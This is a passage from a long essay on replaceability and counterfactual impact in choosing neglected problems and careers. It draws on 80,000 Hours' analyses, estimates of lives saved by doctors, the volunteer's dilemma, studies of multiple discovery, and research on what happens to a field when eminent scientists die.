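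Prizes and author lists are weaker evidence than they seem, because they show how many people took part, not how many were hard to replace. If one exceptional scientist runs a laboratory with thirty competent assistants, their paper may well list all thirty-one as authors.

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied that he did not expect MIRI to build most of a safe AI itself. He wanted it to do technical research partly because hard technical problems attract very able young people. His example was Paul Christiano, who came for a puzzle about using cryptography to confine an AI, spent more than 200 hours talking to another researcher, and became one of the most useful thinkers on strategy. Muehlhauser suspected that the easiest route to general AI was "a ton of bodies and computing power", but he hoped that a small group with rare philosophical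 skill, which large companies were not looking for, might reach a safe design first. His guess about the easiest route has held up better than Yudkowsky's, since the strongest AI systems now come from large companies with enormous computing budgets, though that doesn't settle what kind of people it takes to make such systems safe.

A newcomer usually can't tell in advance whether she is exceptional. Suppose one researcher in 1,000 could clear up the confusion, and that one such person is enough. The next person to join a field of 20 has about a 0.1 per cent chance of being the first who could do it. In a field of 1,000 the chance is about 0.04 per cent, because the field probably has such a person already. The smaller field is still better, but by a factor of less than three, compared with fifty under the logarithmic model. If she already knows she is not exceptional, on these assumptions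 she adds nothing in either field.

Later writers have continued the argument. *The Myth of the Myth of the Lone Genius* rejects the idea that lone geniuses are a myth. One reader replied in the comments that geniuses do speed up science, but that a shortage of them is rarely what holds it back. Gwern's *‘small groups’ directory* collects examples of close-knit, competitive groups that made easy discoveries earlier generations had missed. A collection like this leaves out the close-knit groups that discovered nothing. If it is any guide, though, a new field may need only a handful of good people in regular contact to get past its worst years, which would fit 80,000 Hours' view that increasing returns stop early.

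### Is the problem overlooked or intractable?

80,000 Hours suggests that anyone considering a neglected problem ask why markets, governments and other altruists have not solved it. Good answers include that the victims can neither pay nor vote, or that the subject falls between two academic disciplines. "Nobody has thought of it" is a poor answer unless one has searched hard for people who have.

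If people did think of it, what happened to them matters. *Science is mining not foraging* advises researchers to "avoid the piles of skeletons", places where many others have already failed. Ten able groups getting nowhere with different methods is strong evidence that a problem is hard, but one group running out of money after two years is hardly evidence at all. People who have left the field are worth asking, since they have less reason to defend it.

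An old failure is a weaker reason to avoid a problem if researchers have since acquired a new tool. *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods* reports that new statistical techniques, X-ray devices, microscopes and spectrometers each made more than ten new fields possible. Muehlhauser said that robotics had become far easier since 1980 because sensors, motors and processors had become so cheap. Someone who wants to take up a problem that earlier researchers failed to solve should be able to name something she has that they lacked.

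A field can also look small because people in neighbouring fields are doing the same work under another name. 80,000 Hours think that most progress on ageing, for example, probably comes from biomedical research with other aims. A problem like that is less neglected than it appears, and those researchers may already have tried the easier approaches.

Finally, she can look for a cheap first experiment and decide beforehand which result would make her give up. If nobody can describe such an experiment, she may spend ten years on the problem without learning whether it was overlooked or hopeless. She should also work out how many other people the project would need before it produced anything, and ask some of them whether they would join.

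## If one person turns the work down, will someone else do it?

A project may need more people but not any particular person. When an institute advertises a post, it usually hires somebody, so a candidate who wants to know what difference she would make has to ask who would get the post if she turned it down. The standard example, which opens 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, is a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If she hadn't taken the job, another surgeon would probably have performed many of the same operations, so her counterfactual impact is smaller than 100 lives saved.

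The better the runner-up would do the job, the less difference a person makes by taking it. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2013) imagines a graduate called Sophie who could save ten lives a week by working for a charity in a poor country. If the runner-up would have saved nine, Sophie's taking the job saves one more life a week.

### What does the runner-up do next?

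This comparison leaves out what happens to the runner-up. She may take another job and displace a third person, who then displaces a fourth. Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, criticised the two-person comparison on these grounds in his thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012), and developed a version that counts every step of the chain. If A is the newcomer, B the runner-up, C the person B displaces, and so on, the sum is

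impact = (A − B in job 1) + (B − C in job 2) + (C − D in job 3) + …

Each bracket is the difference between what two people would achieve in the same job. The chain stops when somebody takes a post that would have stayed empty, or leaves the occupation.

Suppose three hospitals each want a surgeon, and the third can't find one unless A enters the profession. The numbers are lives saved.

| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Total |
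|---|---|---|---|---|
| A turns the job down | B saves 95 | C saves 74 | no surgeon | 169 |
| A takes the job | A saves 100 | B saves 80 | C saves 60 | 240 |

A's impact is 5 + 6 + 60 = 71 lives, although comparing her only with B would give 5. If the third hospital had no vacancy and C left surgery instead, the total would be 11. Most of A's impact therefore depends on how the chain ends, which she will probably never find out. If she thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that it ends in an extra post, she should expect to save 11 + 0.4 × 60 = 35 lives. To compare surgery with another career, she would need to do the same calculation for that career.

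The smaller steps can also add up. The forum post *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* describes a software developer who joins one charity, which frees the runner-up to join a second. The person the second charity would otherwise have hired then goes to a third. Each charity ends up with a slightly better developer than it would otherwise have had.

People further down the chain may care about different things. If the biologist takes the post in the small group, the runner-up might start her own project on the same danger, or she might go into cancer research. A biologist who thinks the danger matters much more than cancer should value the first outcome more. The longer the chain, the less likely the people in it are to share the biologist's priorities.

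### How many jobs does one more worker create?

Economics gives some indication of how often the chain ends in an extra post. When one more person is willing to do a kind of work, wages fall very slightly, so employers hire a little more and some of the other workers leave for better pay elsewhere. Let e_d, the size of the elasticity of demand, be the percentage by which employers increase hiring when wages fall by 1 per cent. Let e_s, the size of the elasticity of supply, be the percentage of other workers who leave after the same fall.

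In an occupation with L workers, a fall in wages by a small fraction p creates e_d × p × L jobs and makes e_s × p × L people leave. Together these must make room for exactly one newcomer, so (e_d + e_s) × p × L = 1. The part that comes from new jobs is

extra jobs = e_d ÷ (e_d + e_s)

If the two elasticities are equal, she adds half a job. If employers have a fixed number of posts, e_d is zero and she adds none. If the other workers would stay for almost any wage, e_s is close to zero and she adds nearly a whole job.

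80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* argues that even in a national labour market, one person entering a field can be expected to have some effect. If 1,000 entrants change the number of jobs, each has a thousandth of that effect on average, even if most of them individually change nothing. It also gives rough figures for different kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Extra jobs per entrant | Reason |
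|---|---|---|
| Medical school places, barristers' training | close to 0 | The number of places is fixed |
| Banking, consultancy | less than 0.5 | Workers can easily move to other industries |
| Charities | perhaps 0.5 to 1 | Staff want to stay even if pay falls |
| Very specialised jobs, such as those at GiveWell | close to 1 | The employer cannot find enough suitable people |

These figures come from economic reasoning, and the few measurements available are inconsistent. One study of nurses put the elasticity of supply to a single hospital between 1.3 and 3.8, while a later one put it at 0.1. If the hospital's elasticity of demand were 0.5, an extra nurse would add 0.12 of a job there under the highest estimate and 0.83 under the lowest.

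The figure for charities also assumes that pay falls when more people apply. A small charity with a fixed salary scale and a grant for three posts will hire three people however many apply, so one more applicant adds at most a better third employee. If the same charity has money for five posts but can find only three suitable people, another suitable applicant fills a post that would otherwise stay empty. A newcomer to a neglected field needs to know whether it is short of money or short of people, which she can't learn from the number of people already in it.

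Some employers have no fixed number of posts. Ben Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* gives the example of Jane Street, a trading firm that hires every qualified person it can find. Someone who joins such a firm takes nobody's place. Paul Christiano replied in the comments that the firm must have chosen its standard somehow, and would probably raise it as the industry filled up. He expected the long-run effect to be much closer to what supply and demand predict. Todd, in the same discussion, put the usual number of extra jobs at 0.2 to 0.8.

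Displacement is also small when the newcomer is much better than the runner-up. 80,000 Hours argue that this is common, because the person with the offer was the top candidate and organisations often say that hiring is hard. But interviews are a noisy test, and the top candidate may be only slightly better than the second, or no better. A rare skill is stronger evidence of a large gap. So is being in the right place in an emergency, as when a government needs help with a pandemic and only a few suitable people already have security clearance. Unpleasant or badly paid jobs may also stay empty, though according to the post about coworkers, some of them can damage a person's health and later career.

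### How many lives does one more doctor save?

The most detailed estimate of this kind concerns doctors. Gregory Lewis trained as one in Britain and later moved to work on biological risks. In an early version, *How many lives does a doctor save?* (2015), Lewis estimated that the average doctor saves about 90 lives over a career, but that becoming a doctor saves about 20 more than would have been saved otherwise. His later figures are much lower.

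80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 1)* calculates the later average from an estimate that medicine has added about five years to each person's life and relieved another five years of poor health. Lewis counts each year of relief as a quarter of a healthy year, which gives 6.25 years of healthy life per person. Britain has about three doctors per 1,000 people, so each doctor's share is about 2,100 years, or 70 lives if 30 healthy years count as one life.

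In *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 2)*, Lewis compared countries to estimate what one more doctor adds. Health improves steeply with the first few doctors and then hardly at all. In a population of 100,000 with 300 doctors, as in Britain, one more doctor is associated with a gain of about five healthy years annually, or 200 over a 40-year career. Richer countries have more doctors, but they also have better health for other reasons. When Lewis controlled for wealth, education and similar factors, the gain fell by half and was no longer statistically significant. He then suggested dividing the estimate by at least two because nurses and other staff share the credit, and by at least two again because another applicant would have taken the place at medical school.

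| Step in the later estimate | Lives saved per career |
|---|---|
| Average for all British doctors | 70 |
| One more doctor, from the comparison of countries | 7 |
| After controlling for wealth, education and other factors | 3.3 |
| After sharing the credit with other staff | 1.7 |
| After allowing for the other applicant | 0.8 |

Lewis rounds the result to one or two lives. Replaceability is the best-known part of the argument about doctors, but it only halves the estimate, whereas diminishing returns divide it by ten. Halving may still overstate the impact of an applicant, since medical schools have a fixed number of places and she changes only who fills one of them. It may understate the impact of someone who has already qualified.

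Todd's section on displacement in the early version seems to contain a slip. He assumed elasticities of 0.5 for demand and 0.75 for supply and concluded that one more willing doctor adds 0.6 of a doctor. The formula gives 0.4, and 0.6 is the fraction of a doctor she displaces. The slip has less effect on the estimate because Todd also assumed that displaced doctors would produce only about 55 per cent as much as the average doctor. The corrected gain is 1 − 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.67 of a doctor, compared with his figure of about 0.8, which lowers the early estimate from 20 lives to about 17.

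Where a doctor works matters much more. 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 3)* applies the same model to Burundi, which has 10 doctors per 100,000 people, and finds that one more would add 141 healthy years annually, compared with 2.5 in Britain. Burundi has one-thirtieth as many doctors per person as Britain, and the gain is 56 times larger, so returns diminish even faster than logarithmically. Lewis is cautious about this result, and thinks poor countries may need better food and sanitation, or health workers with less training, more than they need doctors. He also points out that Médecins Sans Frontières, which sends doctors to such places, is selective about whom it takes but always wants donations. A doctor who applies there may therefore be fairly replaceable, even though the patients are badly short of doctors.

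### Why 80,000 Hours retreated

Replaceability was one of the first ideas that 80,000 Hours promoted, but in 2015 the organisation began giving it much less weight. People had been using the argument to dismiss both the good they would do at an effective charity and the harm they would do in a damaging industry. Both conclusions require the counterfactual effect to be close to zero, but the argument shows only that it is smaller than the direct effect, so it can still be large.

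80,000 Hours admitted they had sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact is typically near zero, and had been slow to correct this claim after seeing people misuse it. They apologised to anyone they had discouraged from taking a job at a high-impact organisation, including their own. They now recommend either investigating the particular case, for instance by asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire the candidate, or relying on things that are easier to judge, such as personal fit and the quality of the organisation's work.

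They kept the general principle and a weaker form of the argument for "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. Few people give away 30 per cent of their income, so whoever took the job instead would probably not have made the same donations. MacAskill had guessed that a typical graduate could do 40 times more good this way than by working for a charity. Replaceability accounted for only a factor of two in that estimate. Another factor of two came from paying for two charity workers, and a factor of ten came from choosing a better charity.

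The retreat affects the argument for neglected problems less than it might seem to. If all the candidates are about equally good, the newcomer's impact is roughly the number of extra workers she brings to a field multiplied by what one more worker adds there. If she adds 0.2 of a worker in cancer research and 0.8 in the small group, that difference alone makes the small group four times better. Under the logarithmic model, a hundredfold difference in size makes it 100 times better, if the two fields are otherwise alike. If she adds half a worker in either field, replaceability cancels out. For advertised posts, replaceability therefore usually decides the choice only at the extremes, where one employer has a fixed number of places and plenty of good applicants, or where the other would have to leave the post empty.

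### "If I don't, someone worse will"

People also use replaceability to justify taking a job they think is wrong. The best-known case is Bernard Williams's example of George, in *Against Utilitarianism*. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, he has small children, and the strain of his wife having to work is harming them. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he opposes chemical warfare. The older man replies that if George refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research with much greater zeal.

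If only the outcome counts, George should apparently accept. But Williams thought George had a strong reason to refuse, whatever the next chemist would do, because weapons research conflicts with George's deepest commitments.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover was more sympathetic to judging actions by their consequences. His 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" discusses a scientist who gives the same excuse for working on chemical weapons, that someone else would do it anyway. Glover pointed out that if this excuse justifies the scientist, it also justifies a hired killer, since somebody can always be found to do that job too. But he did not think a general rule against such work would solve the problem, and recommended looking more closely at the consequences.

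He began with the second step of the chain, what the two people would do otherwise. The other applicants probably don't choose their work for its usefulness, so if the scientist takes the weapons job, the person he displaces may do little of value elsewhere. If the scientist refuses, he can look for something useful to do. Suppose George would do 4 units of harm a year in the laboratory and his zealous rival would do 10, while in other jobs George would do 5 units of good and the rival 1. If George accepts, the total is −4 + 1 = −3. If he refuses, it is −10 + 5 = −5, so he should accept. But if George could do 8 units of good elsewhere, refusing would give −10 + 8 = −2, and he should refuse, even though the rival would do much more harm in the laboratory. George, however, has hardly any other prospects.

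Glover also considered the effect on other people. A scientist who refuses on principle makes weapons work a little less respectable, which an applicant who fails to get the job does not. The scientist who refuses can also campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. If he accepts and works as slowly as he can without being sacked, he has to deceive his colleagues for years, which may corrupt the rest of his life. These are good reasons for a well-known scientist to refuse, but Glover conceded that they might not be enough for an obscure one with a large family and no other offers.

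In that case, Glover thought a person should follow the consequences. He named the opposing view after Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that lies might come into the world, and even rule it, but not through him. Glover objected that other people may suffer so that one person can keep their hands clean. He argued that we can admire someone who refuses for this reason and still think the refusal was a mistake. Glover and Williams disagree over whether it matters morally who does the harm. Estimates of counterfactual impact can't settle that, because they measure only how much harm there is.

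MacAskill went further than Glover, arguing that a morally controversial job may often be the better choice if it pays for large donations. In his example, Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company. Someone else would have taken the job, so she causes no extra emissions, and the people she helps with her salary are better off. He compares her to Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than a replacement would have.

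Schindler's case is convincing because he did less for the Nazis than the next man would have and also saved people the next man would not have. Sophie's case depends on an assumption that the labour-market formula contradicts. If one more willing engineer adds 0.4 of a job, she is partly responsible for some extra production and has to set the resulting emissions against her donations. 80,000 Hours later said they regretted using replaceability as a partial defence of harmful jobs, pointing out that most non-consequentialist moral theories forbid shooting somebody even if a hitman is about to do it anyway.

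### When nobody has advertised the work

In many neglected fields, the most important work has no employer, salary or applicants. The few people who have noticed the problem may each assume that someone else will do the work, with the result that nobody does it.

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described a simple version of this situation in 1985 and called it the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose n people know about a problem that any one of them could solve. If anyone acts, everyone gains a benefit b. Whoever acts gives up an amount c, which is smaller than b. Each person would rather act than have nobody act, but would prefer to leave it to someone else.

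If they can't agree on who should do it and are all in the same position, the natural solution is for each of them to act with the same probability. Let q be the chance that a person abstains. Someone who acts gets b − c for certain. Someone who abstains gets b unless all the n − 1 others abstain as well, so on average she gets b × (1 − q^(n−1)). People will leave the choice to chance only if the two options are equally good:

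b − c = b × (1 − q^(n−1))

This gives q^(n−1) = c/b, so each person abstains with probability

q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

and the chance that nobody acts is

q^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1))

If acting costs half of what each person gains, so that c/b = 0.5, the results are as follows.

| People who know | Chance that each one acts | Chance that nobody acts | Chance that none of the others acts |
|---|---|---|---|
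| 2 | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 16% | 42% | 50% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 49.7% | 50% |

A larger group is more likely to leave the problem alone, because each member is less likely to act and this more than offsets the greater numbers. The last column, which matters most for replaceability, shows that a person who acts is the only one to do so half of the time, whether two people know about the problem or a hundred. In this model, the fact that many other people know about a problem is no reason to think that someone else will do the work.

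The model also shows that a problem's size can't fully explain its neglect. If ten people each stood to gain 100 times what they would give up by acting, the chance that nobody acted would be only 0.6 per cent. When a vast problem does go untouched, the people who know about it probably gain little from solving it, perhaps because the benefit goes to strangers or to people not yet born. If they would give up more than they would gain, they will never act, however many of them there are. A newcomer who cares much more about those who would benefit therefore has good reason to think that the others won't solve the problem if she doesn't.

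### Do people behave like this?

In a well-known related experiment in 1968, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students sit in separate rooms and talk over an intercom. Each student heard another apparently have a seizure, but the other voices were recordings. Of the students who thought they were the only listener, 85 per cent went for help before the seizure ended. This fell to 62 per cent when they thought there was one other listener, and 31 per cent when they thought there were four.

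Individuals helped less in larger groups, as the model predicts. But if the other listeners had been real and had independently behaved in the same way, the chance that nobody helped would have been about the same in groups of every size, at 15 per cent for one listener, 14 per cent for two and 16 per cent for five.

Experiments with money are closer to Diekmann's game, because the researchers set b and c. In 1995, Axel Franzen tested groups of between two and 101 people. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, but the rate levelled off well above zero, so a large group almost always had a volunteer. In 2017, Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Angela Smith also found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, but the chance of having no volunteer fell, whereas under Diekmann's model it should rise. They explained this with a model in which people's choices are partly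 random. If each of 100 people has a 5 per cent chance of acting for reasons of their own, the chance that nobody acts is 0.6 per cent.

These results count against the more pessimistic half of the theory, at least for small favours. A volunteer in the laboratory gives up only a little money, and only once. Few people will spend ten years on an obscure research problem on a whim, so such accidental volunteers may not exist for a grand challenge. One person is also rarely enough to solve a grand challenge, and someone who might have started alone may hesitate if the work will achieve nothing unless others join.

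### When only a few people know

The n in the model is the number of people who know about the problem and could act on it. That number may be tiny even if the problem threatens everyone. If n is one, there is no dilemma, because the problem will stay unsolved unless that person acts, at least until somebody else notices it.

The evidence suggests that each person in a group of a few still matters more than each person in a large group. On Darley and Latané's figures, a student who helped would have been the only one to do so 38 per cent of the time with one other listener, and 23 per cent of the time with four. The difference is larger if group size doesn't affect how likely each person is to act. If each person has a 10 per cent chance of taking up a problem, the chance that nobody else does so is 81 per cent when two others know about it and 12 per cent when twenty do.

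Members of a small group also have the advantage of being able to ask each other who will do the work. If two researchers have noticed the same danger, each can easily assume that the other is handling it, and one conversation can prevent both from waiting. It may also show that one of them is replaceable, because the other would gladly do the work if she knew that nobody else was going to. The first researcher's contribution is then only what she would do better or sooner than her colleague.

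She can also tell more people. According to the model this could backfire, because raising the number who know from two to ten raises the chance that nobody acts from 25 to 46 per cent. The experiments suggest that telling more people would more likely help, especially if she looks for people who care about the problem as much as she does and asks one of them directly. Even if she tells nobody, other people may soon find the problem, or its solution, on their own.

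## Would the discovery have been made anyway?

People have often made the same discovery independently. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both invented calculus, Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for a telephone on the same day. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases in "Are Inventions Inevitable?". They thought that once a society has the necessary knowledge, somebody will put it together, no matter which individuals are alive. If they were right, even the only researcher on a problem may be replaceable, because someone else would eventually make the same discovery.

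The sociologist Robert Merton had collected 264 cases of multiple discovery by 1961. Two people had made the same discovery in 179 of these cases, three people in 51, and as many as nine people in two cases. The discoveries were often further apart in time than Bell's and Gray's. In about a fifth of the cases they came within a single year, but in about a third they were ten years or more apart.

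Merton wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators are paying attention to the problem. A neglected problem doesn't meet the second condition, so this version of his theory doesn't predict that someone else will solve it.

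Merton also claimed, more boldly, that all discoveries are in principle multiples. *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives one of his examples, Henry Cavendish, who died in 1810 leaving many unpublished results that other people later rediscovered. For instance, Cavendish had worked out the relation between voltage and current by about 1781, and Georg Ohm published it in 1827. Merton thought that most discoveries appear to have a single discoverer only because one person published and everyone else stopped. According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, Merton took scientists' concern for priority as evidence, since they would have little reason to hurry if nobody else were close to the same discovery.

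The claim that a discovery would have been made anyway is hard to test, because people who might have made it give up once they read about it. A list of multiples (discoveries that two or more people made independently) can't test the claim either, since it leaves out discoveries that only one person made. Some people on the early lists may not have found the same thing as their supposed rivals. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*, critics attacked Ogburn and Thomas for being imprecise about this.

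### How often do rivals find the same thing?

Measuring the rate requires a record of every project in a field, including those that lost the race to publish. Structural biology has something close to this. Its researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require them to deposit each structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication, and the archive keeps it secret until the paper appears. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) used these records to find teams that had finished work on the same protein, or a very similar one, before either could see the other's result.

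In one such race, the University of California, Irvine, and Leiden University both sought the structure of an enzyme bound to its partner protein. Leiden collected its data in February 2012 and Irvine in September, but Irvine deposited its structure a week before Leiden, in March 2013. Irvine's structure became public that June and Leiden's in August. The Leiden team reported that the two proteins sat in essentially the same position in both structures. Without the Irvine team, everyone else would have waited two more months for the structure.

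Hill and Stein found 1,611 races among 67,297 projects between 1999 and 2017. Just under 5 per cent of projects took part in a race, and about half of those lost. On average, the losing structure came out a little over four months after the winning one. The gap is short partly because they counted a race only if the loser had deposited its structure before the winner's came out, and the archive publishes every structure within a year of deposit.

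Hill and Stein also looked at teams that had collected their data but not yet deposited a structure when a rival published. These teams took another 2.1 years on average. The sample for this comparison had 1,778 such cases and 979 in which the losing team had already deposited a structure, so the chance of losing to a rival at either stage was probably nearer 7 per cent than 2.5. The longer gap overstates how long the world would have waited without the winner, because teams that knew they had lost tended to take time to add more structures and shift their papers towards how the protein works.

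Hill and Stein then asked 822 structural biologists how likely a rival was to publish first while their own paper was under review. The average guess was 27 per cent, but the figure in the archive's records was about 3 per cent. This weakens Merton's argument from scientists' concern for priority, because scientists seem to worry about many more rivals than they have.

The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, compares an earlier draft of this study with evidence from other fields. In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Sixty-three per cent said that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their career, and 1.2 per cent said it had already happened on their current project. If they were halfway through their projects on average, this would happen to about 2.5 per cent of projects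 before they were finished. In evolutionary medicine, 5.6 per cent of the new technical words that caught on appeared in more than one paper in their first year, though sometimes the same author wrote both papers.

Patents give a far lower figure. Until 2013, the US patent office held a proceeding when two applicants claimed the same invention. Even if all 1,329 decisions from 1998 to 2014 concerned real double inventions, they would amount to about 0.02 per cent of successful applications. This figure excludes any overlap that nobody noticed.

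Michael Bikard, a management scholar, looked for pairs of papers that later authors repeatedly cite side by side in the same bracket, which suggests they credit both with the same finding. In *Essays on the Production and Commercialization of New Scientific Knowledge* (2013), he identified 578 simultaneous discoveries this way, and a later version of the list has 10,927 pairs. Journals had often printed the two papers one after the other. The pairs come from a database of 29.3 million papers, but his method only works on papers with enough citations, so dividing the number of pairs by the number of papers would underestimate how often simultaneous discoveries occur.

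### If one team stops, how long until another succeeds?

A scientist who wants to know her counterfactual impact needs to know whether somebody would find the result later, as well as whether a rival is about to find it now. Clancy makes a rough estimate of this from the rates above. If p is the chance that somebody else publishes the result in any given year, then

chance that nobody has published it after T years = (1 − p)^T

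and the average wait is 1/p years.

| Chance per year | Still missing after 5 years | After 20 years | After 50 years | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% | 1,000 years |
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 61% | 100 years |
| 2.5% | 88% | 60% | 28% | 40 years |
| 10% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% | 10 years |

If a typical project takes a year and has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of a rival publishing first, there is a better than even chance that nobody else will publish the result in the next 20 years. If the project takes two years, that chance rises to 74 to 82 per cent.

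Clancy warns that p may change over time. A result may become easier to find as people fill in the knowledge around it, or less likely to turn up as the field moves on. The rates also leave out people who avoid a topic because they know somebody is working on it. Hill and Stein say that protein crystallography was small enough in its early days for an honour system to discourage scientists from taking up projects they knew others had in progress. In a field of 20 people who all know each other, two may never publish the same result, but if one drops a project, another may take it over the next month. A low rate of collisions in a small field is therefore weak evidence that its members are hard to replace.

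Wars have provided a different kind of test by cutting groups of scientists off from each other. Clancy describes a study of the First World War by Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations that went to the other side's papers fell by 85 per cent. The titles of papers on the two sides became less alike each year until the war ended. Each side's wartime needs may explain some of this, but it is not what one would expect if scientists everywhere were about to make the same discoveries.

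The Cold War separated Soviet and American mathematicians for decades. After it ended, Persi Diaconis, then at Harvard, asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. He had already asked everyone in America who might know the answer, and he turned to a Soviet mathematician because they had done a lot of work on such problems. Yet the arrival of Soviet research did not transform American mathematics. The total number of papers and the citations they received changed little. The most important ideas may have already crossed the border, or people on both sides may have found them independently.

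### Does it matter how important the idea is?

Hill and Stein's data support the second explanation. Papers on proteins that two teams had solved received an average of 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others. The number of teams also rises with a protein's apparent importance, which Hill and Stein estimated using only information that scientists had before they started. The most popular group of similar proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Hill and Stein explain this in *Race to the Bottom* with a model in which the most promising projects attract the most entrants.

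Clancy concludes that independent discovery is fairly common for ideas people expect to be important, and much less common for other ideas. If an important result has a 10 per cent chance of being discovered each year, the chance that it is still undiscovered after 20 years is 12 per cent. He thinks the ideas most at risk of being missed are those whose importance becomes clear only after they are discovered, because few people look for them and it may be a long time before anyone tries again.

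A problem that hardly anyone recognises as important belongs in this last group. This supports the fifth premise of the argument for neglected problems, that nobody else will do the work in time, but only while the problem stays obscure. Suppose a result has a 1 per cent chance of appearing each year while few people care about the problem. The chance that it is still missing after 20 years is 82 per cent if nothing changes, but 32 per cent if the problem becomes famous after ten years and the yearly chance rises to 10 per cent. Someone deciding whether to take up such a problem therefore needs to guess when other people will notice it, which she can't infer from the present size of the field.

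Other people may overlook the problem itself rather than its solution. Once somebody has stated a problem clearly and convinced others that it matters, many people may be able to solve it. The person who did the convincing would then be harder to replace than those who solved it.

Two proofs of VP ≠ VNP from 2026 show how suddenly the yearly chance of a discovery can rise. This algebraic counterpart of the more famous conjecture P ≠ NP had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. The determinant takes a manageable number of additions and multiplications even for a large table. VP ≠ VNP means that the permanent does not, because no fixed power of the table's size is enough operations. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson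 reported that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), called the result, for now, "the most important computational complexity result of the year".

For more than 40 years nobody had proved the conjecture, and then two proofs appeared within a day of each other. Both companies had probably built AI systems capable of the work at about the same time. The release dates don't show when each company found its proof, and a company with a finished proof has good reason to publish as soon as a rival does. Still, if either company had not tried, a proof would probably have appeared soon anyway. The example fits Clancy's conclusion, because every complexity theorist knew the problem was important, and it was precise enough to give to a machine. Two companies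 with equally good systems would be much less likely to solve the same problem at nearly the same time if hardly anyone had thought of it.

### What happens when scientists disappear?

Scientists' sudden deaths provide a more direct test of whether scientists are replaceable. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang followed the coauthors of 112 eminent life scientists who had died unexpectedly. The coauthors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 per cent and stayed lower. The fall was larger for those whose research was close to the dead scientist's, which suggests that they had lost a source of ideas and not just useful connections.

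In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) later studied what happened to the field as a whole. They examined 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Using an algorithm that groups papers by subject, they identified 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had recently worked. They compared these with similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive, excluding the leading scientists' own papers so that the number of papers would not fall merely because one of them had stopped writing.

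After a star scientist's death, papers by former collaborators fell about 21 per cent relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by everyone else rose 8.6 per cent. Collaborators had written only about 11 per cent of the papers, so the drop in their papers reduced the subfield's output by about 2 per cent, while the extra papers by other scientists added nearly 8 per cent. Azoulay and colleagues put the overall increase at about 5 per cent, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

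The extra papers came mainly from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but used newer ideas from elsewhere, and mostly did not cite the star. The increase was largest among the most highly cited papers. The stars do not seem to have kept outsiders out deliberately, since only three of the 452 had sat on the main funding panels in the five years before they died, and another three had edited journals. The increase was concentrated in subfields that had lost an especially distinguished scientist, so outsiders may not have wanted to compete with them.

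This is limited evidence that even the best scientists are replaceable, or that some of them hold others back. The newcomers did not publish more in total after they moved, so at least some of their new papers replaced work they would have done in other subfields. The stars were also 61 years old on average when they died, and had already made most of their discoveries. The newcomers could build on those discoveries, or at least on a field that the star had helped to create. To learn whether somebody else would have made the stars' discoveries, we would have to know what happens when such people never start their careers.

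Fabian Waldinger has studied a much larger loss. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed more than 1,000 academics from German universities, about 15 per cent of the total, most of them because they were Jewish. His *Peer Effects in Science* (2012) found that physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their posts did not publish less after their departments lost eminent colleagues. His *Quality Matters* (2010), however, found that when mathematics departments lost their best professors, doctoral students there became less likely to publish their dissertations in leading journals or to become professors themselves.

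In *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), Waldinger compared the effects of the Nazi dismissals of scientists with those of wartime damage to university buildings. Losing 10 per cent of its scientists reduced a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations, roughly four times the effect of losing 10 per cent of its buildings. Departments recovered from the bombing, but the effect of the dismissals lasted for decades. German universities evidently could not hire equally good replacements for everyone they had dismissed. Many of the dismissed scientists kept working abroad, so Germany's losses don't show which discoveries the world would have missed without them.

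### Which discoveries are missing from the record?

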